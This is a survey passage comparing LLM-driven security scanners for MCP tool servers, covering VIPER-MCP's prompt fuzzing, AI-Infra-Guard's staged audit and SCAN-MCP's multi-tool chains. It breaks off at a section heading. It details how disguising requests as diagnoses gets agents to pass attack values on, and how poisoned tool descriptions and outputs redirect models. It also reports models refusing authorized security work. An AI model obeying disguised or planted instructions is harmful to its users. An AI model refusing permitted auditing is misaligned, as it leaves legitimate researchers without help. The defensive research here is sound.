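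The result is a short record that names a tool, a kind of flaw and a line of code. If several tools could lead to the same line, VIPER-MCP creates a record for each and tries them all. It also passes the list of sinks it found to the second phase, which monitors them while the server runs.

### Searching for a request that works

The second phase is a form of fuzzing, a testing method that runs a program on many inputs, keeps those that get furthest and varies them. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already applied this method to applications built around language models. Its system, AgentFuzz, found 34 previously unknown flaws in 20 such applications, and 23 of the flaws received CVEs. Like VIPER-MCP, AgentFuzz started from plain-language requests, scored them and had separate methods for changing the task requested and the values included. It measured progress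 partly by how far the program's execution still was from the sink, whereas VIPER-MCP leaves the scoring to a language model and attacks tool servers.

For each record, a model called the exploit generator receives the tool's input format, the sink, the kind of flaw and the path through the code. It writes four requests with the same aim in different styles. The first adds as little text as possible around the attacker's value. The second asks the agent to verify that the tool handles the value correctly, the third asks it to diagnose a supposed malfunction, and the fourth presents the task as a routine step in a larger job.

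A proxy agent takes the place of the victim's assistant. It connects to the server, sees all the tools, and chooses which to call and with what values. VIPER-MCP runs all four requests through the proxy agent and logs every call and response.

It also inserts hooks into the server, small pieces of code that run whenever the program calls one of the monitored sinks. Each hook records the values the sink received and whether they included the attacker's input, so this evidence does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

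Such evidence matters because language models can produce attacks that only appear to work. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes several such attacks that a model wrote as proofs of concept for known flaws. Some programs printed the expected result. Others contained their own imitation of the vulnerable code and attacked that. One program reported success if a certain file existed, whether or not the attack had created it. A hook in the real server would have recorded no call to the sink for the first two kinds of program.

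A hook's record is evidence of a vulnerability only if the server should have rejected the recorded value. A file-reading tool, for example, passes its user's input to a file function even in normal use.

### Scoring the attempts

After each attempt, a language model acting as judge reads the calls, the responses and the hooks' records. It gives two scores from 0 to 10:

- The structure score, S_str, measures whether the request led the agent to the right tool. A call to the intended tool scores highest, and a call to an unrelated one scores low.
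- The parameter score, S_par, measures how far the attacker's value penetrated. It rises when the value arrives at the tool, again when it reaches the sink, and again if the characters that make it dangerous are still intact there.

A scheduler, also a language model, uses these scores and the logs to decide what to change. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the framing of the request and keeps its aim. If the agent chose the right tool but the value did not get through, VIPER-MCP keeps the task and changes only the value or a small detail of it. Changing the framing as well could send the agent to another tool just when the value had started to work. In both cases, VIPER-MCP writes four new versions, one in each style, runs them all and keeps the one with the highest sum of the two scores.

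The kept versions go into a pool, from which VIPER-MCP picks the next request to develop. It ranks them by their fitness:

F = S_str + S_par − ρ − κ

A request's selection penalty, ρ, grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP picks it. The chain penalty, κ, is shared by all requests aimed at the same tool and taint path, and grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP picks any of them. A perfect request would have a fitness of 20 if VIPER-MCP had not yet picked any request on its path.

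VIPER-MCP draws the next request at random from the five fittest. Each request's chance is proportional to its fitness minus the lowest fitness in the pool, plus 1. The table shows the effect with invented scores for a pool of three requests. A and B target one tool, C targets another, and VIPER-MCP has so far picked only A.

| Request | S_str | S_par | F after 2 picks of A | Chance of being next | F after 12 picks of A | Chance of being next |
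|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first tool) | 10 | 6 | 14 | 60% | 4 | 10% |
| B (first tool) | 10 | 2 | 11 | 30% | 6 | 30% |
| C (second tool) | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 60% |

A is the most likely pick at first because of its high scores. After 12 picks, the two penalties have taken 12 points off A, and the search will probably switch to C. Without the penalties, VIPER-MCP could use most of its attempts on a request that always fails at the same check.

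### Five rounds against lanhu-mcp

Sun and colleagues describe each step of the search on lanhu-mcp, the server whose message tool copies a project number from a web address into a file path. The developer expected a number, but the code accepts any text.

1. Of the four opening requests, the diagnostic one scored best. It asked the agent to find out why the messages of a certain project would not load.
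2. VIPER-MCP changed the framing so that the request explicitly named the tool's address input. The agent now chose the right tool reliably.
3. The scheduler switched to the value, and VIPER-MCP replaced the project number with a path to a file outside the intended folder. The agent tidied up the address and put an ordinary number back.
4. The log showed this substitution. VIPER-MCP therefore wrote a complete address in the usual format, with the file path in the place of the number. The agent left it unchanged, and a hook recorded that the path had reached the file function.
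5. A last adjustment of the value produced the full effect. Because the request asked for a diagnosis, the agent displayed the contents of the retrieved file in its answer.

A scanner that stopped after the third round would have missed the flaw. The agent had no information about the faulty code, but it tended to correct odd-looking values, and this happened to protect the server.

An attack on a server called context-sync took eight rounds for a similar reason. Its Git tool, which manages versions of code, puts a file path into a shell command, and the attack needed punctuation that the agent kept neutralizing. VIPER-MCP had a suitable value by the third round, but the judge found that the agent's actual call contained a different one. VIPER-MCP used most of the remaining rounds to work on wording that would make the agent pass the value on unchanged.

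All the proofs of concept that Sun and colleagues published are user requests, and several name the tool to call. Such requests are realistic for a public chatbot connected to tools, where any visitor can type one, but less realistic for an assistant on a private laptop, where an attacker would more likely have to plant the text in a document or web page. The study's threat model includes planted text, but the published examples don't show how often an assistant would obey it.

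A flaw that VIPER-MCP failed to trigger through its proxy agent could still be exploitable if an attacker can send requests directly to the server over the internet, because no model would correct the values the attacker sends.

### From a hit to a confirmed flaw

During the search, VIPER-MCP counts a hit as soon as the attacker's value reaches the sink through the intended tool. The attack may still fail, for example because a file is missing from the test machine or a command takes too long. Sun and colleagues accept such attempts as strong evidence because the obstacle lies in the test environment and may not exist on a real user's computer.

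VIPER-MCP used a stricter standard to count new flaws. The agent had to call the intended tool, the value had to reach the sink, and the attack had to have an observable effect, such as creating a file or revealing one that should have been inaccessible. The test on 260 servers and the experiments described below appear to use the looser standard, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the number of confirmed flaws.

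A language model called the validator decides whether an attempt meets either standard. It can make mistakes, but it works from the hooks' records and the logged calls, and a human can check its verdict against them.

Sun and colleagues then ran VIPER-MCP on a large share of the public tool servers on GitHub. They collected 47,647 repositories, removed those that were not servers or used other programming languages, and scanned the remaining 39,884 with GPT-5.4. The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws that met the stricter standard. They reported all 106 to the developers, and 67 had received CVEs by publication. A CVE is some outside support for a finding, but the organization that assigns it does not necessarily repeat the attack.

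About half of the flaws with CVEs are command injections, and about a third are path traversals. One of the flaws is in a server called command-executor, which is meant to run commands. Under the study's rules, running a command there is not a flaw in itself, so the finding is valid only if the attack broke a limit the developer had set.

The scan confirmed 2.7 new flaws for every 1,000 repositories. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure leaves out flaws that were already public, flaws of other kinds and any flaws in servers that VIPER-MCP could not start.

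VIPER-MCP's findings are much more useful to a developer than MCPSafetyScanner's sample reports. Each identifies the tool, the taint path and a request that triggers the flaw, so the developer can fix the code and resend the request to check the fix. For command injection, Sun and colleagues recommend passing the program and its inputs to the operating system as separate items, so that an attacker's input cannot add commands. For path traversal, the server should work out a file's final location before checking that it lies in the allowed folder.

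VIPER-MCP measured running time on 500 randomly chosen servers. Scans averaged 926 seconds per server, or about 15 minutes, and more than 90% finished within half an hour. Code analysis took 83 seconds on average, and the attacks took most of the rest. At this rate, scanning all 39,884 repositories one after another would take about 428 days, or roughly four days for each confirmed flaw. Running many scans in parallel would shorten the wait but not the total computing time. MCPSafetyScanner needed less than a minute for four servers, so VIPER-MCP's accuracy requires a much longer running time.

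### Removing one part at a time

Sun and colleagues removed or weakened one part of VIPER-MCP at a time and tested each version on the 130 vulnerable servers to find out which parts matter.

| Version | Servers triggered | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 120 | 7.7% |
| Without the pass that ties taint paths to tools | 85 | 34.6% |
| With random choice of the next request | 77 | 40.8% |
| With one method of change instead of two | 86 | 33.8% |

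Sun and colleagues call the third version "w/o Prompt Evolution", but it still rewrites its requests over several rounds. The only change is that it ignores the requests' scores when choosing which one to develop next. The experiment therefore shows the value of using scores to guide that choice, but does not show how many servers VIPER-MCP would trigger with a single attempt.

The losses are large, and it makes sense that each part helps. Their exact size is less certain because the full system had already succeeded on 67 of the 130 servers before the test, and an altered version could hardly do better on those. The differences between the three weakened versions are also too small to establish which part matters most.

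### Which model plays which role

Sun and colleagues next tested how much the results depend on the language models. They compared five: the open models GLM-4-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, one model filled all four analytical roles (writing the attacks, deciding what to change, scoring and validating), and the same model or another served as the proxy agent. The table gives the number of vulnerable servers, out of 130, on which each combination triggered a flaw, with analytical models in the rows and proxy agents in the columns.

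| | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | GLM-4-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 86 | 86 | 88 | 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 72 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 | 74 | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 | 29 | 26 | 25 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of servers on which VIPER-MCP triggered flaws depended far more on the model that planned the attacks than on the one that carried them out. With GPT-5.4-mini in the analytical roles, it triggered flaws on 83 to 88 servers. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in those roles, it triggered flaws on 0 to 2, because the model refused to write requests that probe for vulnerabilities. Qwen3-235B also did poorly, but Sun and colleagues do not attribute its results to refusals.

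As the proxy agent, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as easy to exploit as the others. When GPT-5.4-mini planned the attacks, they succeeded through Haiku on 83 servers. Haiku's safety training stopped the audit almost completely because the model refused the auditor's openly stated task. The training gave the servers little protection, though, because Haiku carried out the same attacks when another model had disguised them as diagnoses or routine work.

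VIPER-MCP also performs worse with a weaker model. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every role reduced the number of servers on which it triggered flaws from 120 to 84. That drop is about as large as the one from removing one of VIPER-MCP's own parts.

Because each model filled all four analytical roles, the experiment does not show which roles Haiku could still perform. It might have been willing to score another model's attacks. VIPER-MCP allows a separate model for each role, so a team that wants to use a model like Haiku could assign only the writing of attacks to a different model.

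### Refusals as an obstacle to auditing

Newer and more capable models also refuse security work, though less completely. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work. The researchers found no refusals in the available transcripts of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or GLM-5.2.

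Each agent had two attempts at every task, and 11 of the 66 runs in which a Claude agent refused still succeeded, because the agent had saved its exploit before refusing or had carried on afterwards. When the agents had only the packaged app and attacked from another app on the same phone, Opus 5 succeeded on 46.2% of the apps, the same share as GPT-5.5. Across all tasks, Opus 5 found 10 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5 and 14 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study can't show how many more Opus 5 would have found without refusals.

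Telling the model that the work is authorized may not reduce refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending computer systems in a US college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. The students may have mentioned authorization mainly in sensitive requests, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed these mentions from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

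The three models in that study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The researchers' warning about agents still applies. A person can rephrase a request after a refusal, but an automated system may fail without anyone noticing. VIPER-MCP rewords what it sends to the proxy agent in every round, but its design has no similar step for the instructions to the model that writes the attacks. If an auditing system counts a refusal as a failed attack, a vulnerable server will look safe.

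Testing software can also record technical errors as refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested four models in 100 runs each, and its software recorded 91 refusals by Claude that were actually error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. An audit should therefore record refusals, technical errors and failed attacks separately.

AI companies have responded with programs that give approved security professionals models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026. The lowest is open to individuals and covers checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Developing exploits requires the second level, which only organizations can apply for. The program covers the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Haiku, and Anthropic warns that even approved users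 may have permitted work refused. The refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues measured come from the program's earlier version, which had a single level.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Daybreak program. The first level, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as reviewing code and sorting vulnerability reports. Writing proofs of concept requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. Some recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, refuse fewer requests only if the user has Red access. A system like VIPER-MCP mainly writes attacks, so an independent researcher running one on these companies' newest models would probably face more refusals than an approved firm.

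Refusals are especially a problem for auditors who want confirmed findings. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to show that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). The same report describes security teams that switch to open models on their own computers after a refusal. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, switching would have worked, but less well. The best open model in the analytical roles, Llama-3.3-70B, triggered flaws on up to 80 servers, 40 fewer than GPT-5.4.

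### What VIPER-MCP cannot examine

VIPER-MCP checks only for the three kinds of flaws its queries cover, not for other injection flaws, missing login checks, logic errors or the disclosure of secrets. A tool that prints every API key on request, like the one on the Everything server, would pass unless one of the three flaws was also present. A tool description with hidden instructions would also pass, because the code analysis traces values through the program and does not assess the description's instructions to the model.

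VIPER-MCP can analyze servers written in JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. Even in these languages, it attacks only the paths that CodeQL found in the first phase. If a path leads to a sink that is not on the list, or runs through code that CodeQL cannot follow, the second phase never tries it, however capable the language model is.

The server also has to run in an isolated test environment. Many servers need an account with an outside service, a database or a particular application, and without it they may not start or may stop before they reach the vulnerable code. Sun and colleagues suggest supplying simple imitations of such services, which would let VIPER-MCP test more servers. The imitations would have to respond realistically enough for a server to reach the vulnerable code.

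## AI-Infra-Guard: an audit in stages with a reviewing agent

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to read both a server's code and its tool descriptions. VIPER-MCP does not check those descriptions for hidden instructions. AI-Infra-Guard also has an agent whose job is to reject doubtful findings. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Securing the AI Agent*. They work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, which develops the framework. The tool-server auditor is one of several modules, and others scan AI infrastructure or test how well a model resists harmful requests.

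### Three stages for code, four for a live server

When the auditor has a server's source code, it works in three stages, each with its own agent. The first agent gathers information about the project, and the second reads the code for flaws. The third reviews the suspected flaws, removes those it considers false and writes up the rest. Each agent receives the previous one's output.

When the auditor has only the address of a running server, the audit has four stages. The first agent gathers information, the second tests for abuse specific to MCP, such as tool poisoning, the third tests for ordinary vulnerabilities, and the fourth reviews the results. In this mode, the auditor sees only the tools' names, descriptions, input formats and responses to calls, which the server sends to any client, but that is enough to check for tool poisoning.

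Within a stage, the agent repeatedly decides what to examine, calls a tool and adds the result to its history. For source code, its main tools read files and run shell commands, mostly to search for suspicious text. For a live server, the agent's main tools list what the server offers and call the server's own tools.

Suppose a server has a tool that compresses folders. The agent searches the code for functions that run shell commands and finds one in this tool. It reads the file and sees that the folder's name comes from another function, so it opens that function's file. There it finds a check that rejects dangerous characters, so it dismisses the suspected flaw. A model that saw only the first file would probably have reported a flaw.

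The stage ends when the agent marks it complete or reaches a fixed step limit. The limit keeps an audit from running indefinitely, but in a large project it could stop the agent before it opens the faulty file.

A long audit can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Before that happens, the system replaces the older part of the history with a summary and keeps the last few exchanges word for word. The summary gives the most space to the current task and unresolved errors, less to what the agent has learned about the code, and the least to finished work. This lets the agent audit a project much larger than the context window, though it may have to reopen a file if the summary leaves out a detail that matters later.

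By default, a strong reasoning model judges vulnerabilities, a model specialized in code reads the implementation, and a cheaper model does simple filtering and sorting. Yang and colleagues chose this arrangement to save money without losing accuracy where judgment is difficult. Using different models for the auditor and the reviewer might also keep the reviewer from repeating the auditor's mistakes, but they report no test of this.

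### Rules in ordinary language

AI-Infra-Guard's rules are instructions in ordinary language, whereas CodeQL needs a formal query for each kind of flaw. Yang and colleagues call this approach "Prompt-as-Rule". Each rule defines a flaw, lists the code patterns that suggest it, and sets the conditions under which the agent must not report it. For command injection, for example, the agent looks for network input that reaches a function that runs commands. It should dismiss or downgrade the finding if the command is built from text that the user typed when starting the program.

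The code auditor has ten rules. Five cover familiar problems:

- ways around a login check
- command injection
- code that steals credentials
- real passwords or keys in the code
- outside text that the program inserts into a prompt without marking it as untrusted

Four rules cover tricks specific to tool servers, such as imitating a well-known tool's name. The tenth applies to agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. The rules' names can mislead: hidden instructions in a tool description fall under "tool shadowing", while "tool poisoning" covers tampering with the values a tool returns.

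None of the ten rules specifically covers path traversal or server-side request forgery, two of the three flaws that VIPER-MCP checks for. The model might still flag them, but without a definition or exclusions to guide it. The two systems therefore cover partly different dangers, and a clean result from one is little evidence that a server is free of the flaws that only the other checks for.

Yang and colleagues consider over-reporting the main failure of auditors based on language models. They argue that a substantial part of every rule has to describe what the agent should not report. They base this on their experience of writing the rules and give no error counts to support it, but MCPSafetyScanner's many false alarms are consistent with their view.

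Under all ten rules, the agent should report only flaws that an attacker can trigger remotely. This restriction removes many trivial warnings, but it is ambiguous for a server on the user's own computer, which an attacker may be able to reach only through text that the assistant reads. If the agent interprets the restriction narrowly, it will discard flaws that VIPER-MCP would exploit through its proxy agent.

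### The response as evidence

On a live server, the auditor writes several test inputs for each threat and calls the tools with them. Its history then contains its own attacks, which it could mistake for signs that the server is dangerous. Yang and colleagues therefore tell it to "analyze the result, not the input". In a SQL injection test, for example, a response containing the contents of the database is evidence of a flaw, but the request itself is not.

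The auditor must also ignore a response that merely repeats the input. Suppose it sends a search tool a command that would print the name of the current user. If the tool replies that it found no results for that text, the response contains the command, but the server hasn't run it. If the reply contains the user's name, the server has probably run the command. To test for leaks, the auditor uses harmless marker strings that it can recognize in a response.

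This standard would have excluded the attacks in MCPSafetyScanner's sample reports, which came with no server responses. But it is weaker than VIPER-MCP's hooks, because some attacks succeed without a visible sign. For example, a tool might run an injected command that creates a file and then return only "done". A hook would record the command, but this auditor would have no evidence of it.

### A reviewer instead of a supervisor

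Like MCPSafetyScanner's supervisor, AI-Infra-Guard's reviewer consolidates findings, but it is also instructed to remove false ones. When it reviews source code, it can consult the files. For example, if an earlier agent reports that a file tool can open any path, the reviewer can look for a check that limits the tool to one folder. MCPSafetyScanner's supervisor cannot do this because it has no access to the code.

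A reviewer that only removes findings can't recover a flaw the earlier agents missed, and it may throw out correct findings along with false ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, a scanner caught 40 of the 50 vulnerable ones and raised 95 false alarms. If a reviewer rejected 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct warnings, 36 correct warnings and 19 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 30% to 65%, while recall would fall from 80% to 72%. This would be a good trade for most developers, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often their reviewer rejects false alarms or correct warnings.

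It is also unclear how thoroughly the reviewer checks a finding. A diagram in the report shows it installing the server in an isolated environment and testing the risk there, but the text mentions only re-checking. If the reviewer only rereads the code, a finding that passes review is still unconfirmed.

The system also discards any finding that lacks a required field, such as its severity or a suggested fix. This makes the results easy for other software to process, but a correct finding can disappear because of a formatting mistake.

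### Accuracy figures for skills, not servers

Yang and colleagues give no error rates for the MCP auditor. The closest figures they publish are for the framework's agent-skill scanner, which follows similar principles but never runs the skill it examines and also consults Tencent's database of known threats. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the auditor examines server code, and they don't show how well it tests live servers.

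The lab built its benchmark, SkillTrustBench, with a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They started from 62,652 real skills, cleaned and balanced the collection, and inserted attacks into some of the skills, producing 5,520 test cases. The cases cover nine kinds of threat, including insecure code by honest developers. Tencent Zhuque Lab's announcement, *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), explains that legitimate skills for system administration may need a shell, and official installation scripts may download and run code. The benchmark therefore includes harmless cases, without which a scanner could score well by flagging every dangerous-looking command.

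The published scores come from a fixed subset of 556 cases, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. Of these, 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. The scoring counts both malicious and suspicious skills as risky, so a scanner gets full credit for calling a malicious skill merely suspicious.

The lab ran the same scanner with nine language models. The table shows results for five of them, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the expected precision if 5% of skills were risky, instead of the 70% in the test.

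| Model | Risky skills caught (of 390) | False alarms (of 166) | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 389 | 11 | 97.3% | 44% |
| GLM 5.1 | 389 | 12 | 97.0% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 | 2 | 99.5% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 375 | 5 | 98.7% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 386 | 31 | 92.6% | 22% |

All five models caught at least 96% of the risky skills, but their false positive rates ranged from 1.2% to 18.7%. The leaderboard ranks models by a combination of precision and recall on the test cases, which puts Claude Opus 4.6 first. Gemini 3.5 Flash would be more useful if few skills were risky, since it raised far fewer false alarms and missed only 13 more risky skills. But it raised only two false alarms, which are too few for a firm estimate. If 5% of skills were risky, its precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 94%.

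The share of risky skills could also be much higher than 5% if "risky" includes careless programming. An audit by the security company Snyk, which Tencent Zhuque Lab cites, found at least one security issue in 37% of the skills on a marketplace.

The lab also tested other companies' scanners with DeepSeek v4 Flash. Cisco's skill scanner had a false positive rate of 24%, compared with 3% for AI-Infra-Guard using the same model. But Tencent helped build the benchmark, and it improves its scanner by collecting errors and adjusting the prompts and rules. If those errors included benchmark cases, the scores would overstate how well the scanner does on new skills.

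### The test on 120 malicious servers

For *When MCP Servers Attack*, outside researchers tested an earlier version of AI-Infra-Guard in September 2025, using GPT-4o, now an old model. A program assembled the 120 malicious servers, ten for each of the 12 classes of attack, from ready-made parts. A scanner got credit only for identifying the attack, not for reporting an unrelated problem.

The table gives AI-Infra-Guard's results for 11 of the classes. The examples come from the researchers' descriptions of each class, and the generated servers may not have contained those exact attacks.

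| Where the attack is | Example | Caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Server's name and description | Posing as the official PayPal server | 0 |
| Launch settings | Giving the server access to the whole disk | 8 |
| Startup code | Installing a backdoor | 10 |
| Tool description | Telling the model to send this tool the results of all others | 4 |
| Tool code | Sending the tool's inputs to an attacker | 7 |
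| Tool output | Telling the model to book a hotel after a flight | 2 |
| Resource description | Falsely promising premium financial data | 0 |
| Resource code | Running hidden code when someone opens the resource | 10 |
| Resource output | Adding a false note that the problems in a log are solved | 7 |
| Prompt description | Asking the user for unnecessary personal details | 5 |
| Prompt code | Running hidden code when the user selects the prompt | 10 |

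The twelfth class consists of ready-made prompts whose text distorts what the user wanted. The researchers describe AI-Infra-Guard's results there as weak.

The scanner detected 37 of the 40 servers with malicious code in their startup routine, tools, resources or prompts, but only 9 of the 40 with misleading names or descriptions. A model can detect a backdoor by reading the code, since few legitimate programs contain one. But a server that poses as PayPal's may have ordinary code, so detecting the fraud requires information about who publishes PayPal's real server.

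Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* reported that Weibo Zhao, one of the researchers, suggested checking whether a server's description matches what its code does. Tencent's skill scanner now makes this kind of comparison. The comparison would help with a tool that does more than it claims, but not with a false identity or with text that misleads the model while describing the code correctly.

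The other scanner in the test, mcp-scan, caught only 4 of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It looks for suspicious patterns in the descriptions and risky data flows between tools, but checks little else on the server. It also has to start the server before scanning it, so malicious startup code would run before the user received any warning.

The figures for individual classes are less precise than they look. The program chose from only five malicious launch commands and seven pieces of malicious startup code, so some of the ten servers in those classes must have contained the same attack. The test also included no harmless servers, so it gives no false positive rate.

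Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, so scanning 1,000 servers one after another would cost about $500 and take about a week. The researchers also found the results unstable, which they attribute to the tool's reliance on a language model. Repeating each scan to even out the differences would multiply the cost and time.

### A later test with harmless servers

In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5 on 134 malicious and 130 harmless servers. They had built 114 of the malicious servers themselves. They were comparing existing scanners with their own detector, Connor, which runs a server and checks whether its behavior departs from its stated purpose.

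| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| mcp-scan | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| Connor | 91.1% | 98.4% |

AI-Infra-Guard found about as many malicious servers as Connor, but its precision implies about 27 false alarms on the 130 harmless servers, compared with 2 for Connor. Its recall looks much better than in 2025, when it caught 63 of the 110 servers in the table above. The newer model may well have helped, but the scoring was also more lenient, because any high-risk warning counted as a detection even if it did not describe the actual attack.

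Huang and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to a lack of context. The scanner flagged instructions to the model and passwords in the code without checking what they were for, and it rated decoding a secret as a serious threat even when the server needed to do so. GPT-5 was therefore still over-reporting in an auditor whose developers consider over-reporting the main problem.

Some of the misses had the opposite cause. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed malicious code as test code because of superficial signs, such as a variable name containing "test". An attacker could exploit this by choosing such names. In other cases, it withheld a warning about access to the system administrator's files because it assumed that the user would lack the necessary rights. Both decisions resemble the exclusions in Tencent's rules, which are meant to prevent false alarms. Such exclusions must be broad enough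 to keep users from learning to ignore warnings, without hiding real attacks.

The researchers then ran the scanners on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 165 of them, but only 2 were malicious. One posed as a PDF reader and contained hidden code that gave an attacker control of the computer. The other was a to-do list that tricked the model into calling a tool that stole cryptocurrency wallet files. Connor flagged 9 servers, including both malicious ones. mcp-scan flagged 212, but neither of them.

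By this count, about one in 80 of AI-Infra-Guard's warnings was correct, even though its precision in the test had been above 80%. Most of the drop is to be expected when malicious servers are so rare. But warnings about accidental flaws in non-malicious servers also counted as false, and AI-Infra-Guard is designed to look for such flaws. The researchers describe manual checks only for the nine servers that Connor flagged, so some of the other 163 warnings may have been useful to a developer. A fairer measure would also give credit for finding vulnerabilities in non-malicious servers, as Zha and colleagues did when they ran version 2.6 on 100 real servers.

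## SCAN-MCP: flaws that appear when tools are combined

VIPER-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard mainly look for flaws within a single tool. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to also find attacks that need several tools on the same server. They published it on November 30, 2026, with a test in which people tried to reproduce every report for a sample of 100 servers.

### A safeguard that two tools defeat

One server in the study has a tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands. The command tool rejects anything on a list of dangerous commands. An attacker can use the file tool to save a forbidden command in a script, then ask the command tool to run the script. That request contains nothing on the list, so the command tool runs the script.

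This is a flaw rather than an intended capability, because the developer meant the list as a limit and the combination exceeds it. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could easily miss it, because the file tool is supposed to write files and the command tool does check its input.

Static analysis is also likely to miss the flaw, because neither tool calls the other. An analyzer that follows calls traces one value to a file and another through a check to the shell.

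A second example is the flaw that a browser-automation server's developer first considered out of scope. The assistant opens an attacker's web page, clicks the file-selection button, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. The first two steps affect only the browser, and uploading is a normal feature. One defense is to limit which files an upload tool can open. Playwright's *File Upload* describes such a limit for its browser server, which by default can open only files in the user's workspace folders.

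Earlier work suggested that such weaknesses are common. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 66 tools from two popular agent frameworks and found 75% vulnerable to attacks that hijack an agent's task and then steal or corrupt information the agent handles.

### From source code to a chain of tools

In its first stage, SCAN-MCP finds the code behind each tool. It searches for the patterns that servers use to register tools, and a language model proposes which function handles each one. SCAN-MCP checks the proposal against the code, then extracts a slice containing that function and the functions it calls, so that the model can focus on the relevant code instead of the whole repository. SCAN-MCP could not match about 11% of the tools in the full collection to their code, so it left them out and missed any flaws they contain.

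In the second stage, the model lists each slice's sources (where data enters) and sinks, and must cite the code for each entry. Zha and colleagues compared 2,792 of these citations with the source code and found that 94% matched, though some differed in formatting. The model then proposes routes from sources to sinks within each tool.

To find links between tools, SCAN-MCP takes every ordered pair on a server and asks the model whether the first tool could supply data to the second, for example through a file or a database, and whether it could create a condition that the second needs. In the browser example, clicking the button opens the file selection that the upload tool requires. At this stage, the model sees only the tools' names and short summaries, not their code.

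SCAN-MCP then applies six fixed checks:

1. The model answered yes to at least one of the two questions for each link.
2. The first tool takes in data that an outsider could control.
3. The last tool performs an operation that could harm the server or expose it to the network.
4. The links connect the tools in order, and no tool appears twice.
5. At least one link carries data.
6. The chain has no more than three links, and therefore no more than four tools.

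The file-and-command example passes all six. The file tool accepts outside text, the command tool runs commands, and the script carries data from one to the other.

These checks run as ordinary code but depend on the model's answers, so a link the model invents will pass the first check. The researchers reviewed the links that SCAN-MCP kept on the 100 servers and judged about 98% correct, but this review did not measure how many real links the model missed. The published checks also do not quite match the results, because one of the 20 chain reports in the sample is labelled as having no data link, and the fifth check should have removed it.

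The number of ordered pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. A server with 10 tools has 90 pairs, and one with 50 has 2,450. But checking all 462 pairs on a server with 22 tools cost only about $0.19 and took less than four minutes.

### Candidate, reported and confirmed

In the third stage, the model drafts a proof of concept for each candidate, and people test it. Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance:

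- A candidate is a possible route or chain that has passed the automatic checks.
- A reported finding also has a proof of concept, which gives the calls to make, the inputs and the effect to expect, such as a new file or an outgoing network request.
- A confirmed finding is one where a person ran the proof of concept in an isolated virtual machine and observed that effect.

The model drafted 470 proofs of concept for the sampled servers. SCAN-MCP rejected 68% of them, and the remaining 150 became reports. Each report includes the expected effect, written before the test, so a tester cannot count other odd behavior as a success.

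This is much stronger evidence than MCPSafetyScanner's sample reports offer, but it does not show whether a confirmed effect is a flaw. One SCAN-MCP case study is a server with a tool that runs shell commands without restriction. Sun and colleagues would exclude such a tool if running commands were its purpose, so some of SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings may be intended features.

Confirmation also doesn't show that an attacker could make an assistant carry out the attack. The testers called the tools themselves, whereas VIPER-MCP has to get its attacks past a language model. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) wrote a request for each of 200 possible chains from 20 open-source agent applications. The agents followed the intended sequence in only 27% of runs at first, but in 95% after the researchers' system used the logs to revise the requests. An assistant can therefore be led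 through most of these chains, but often only with carefully worded instructions.

### The results on 100 servers

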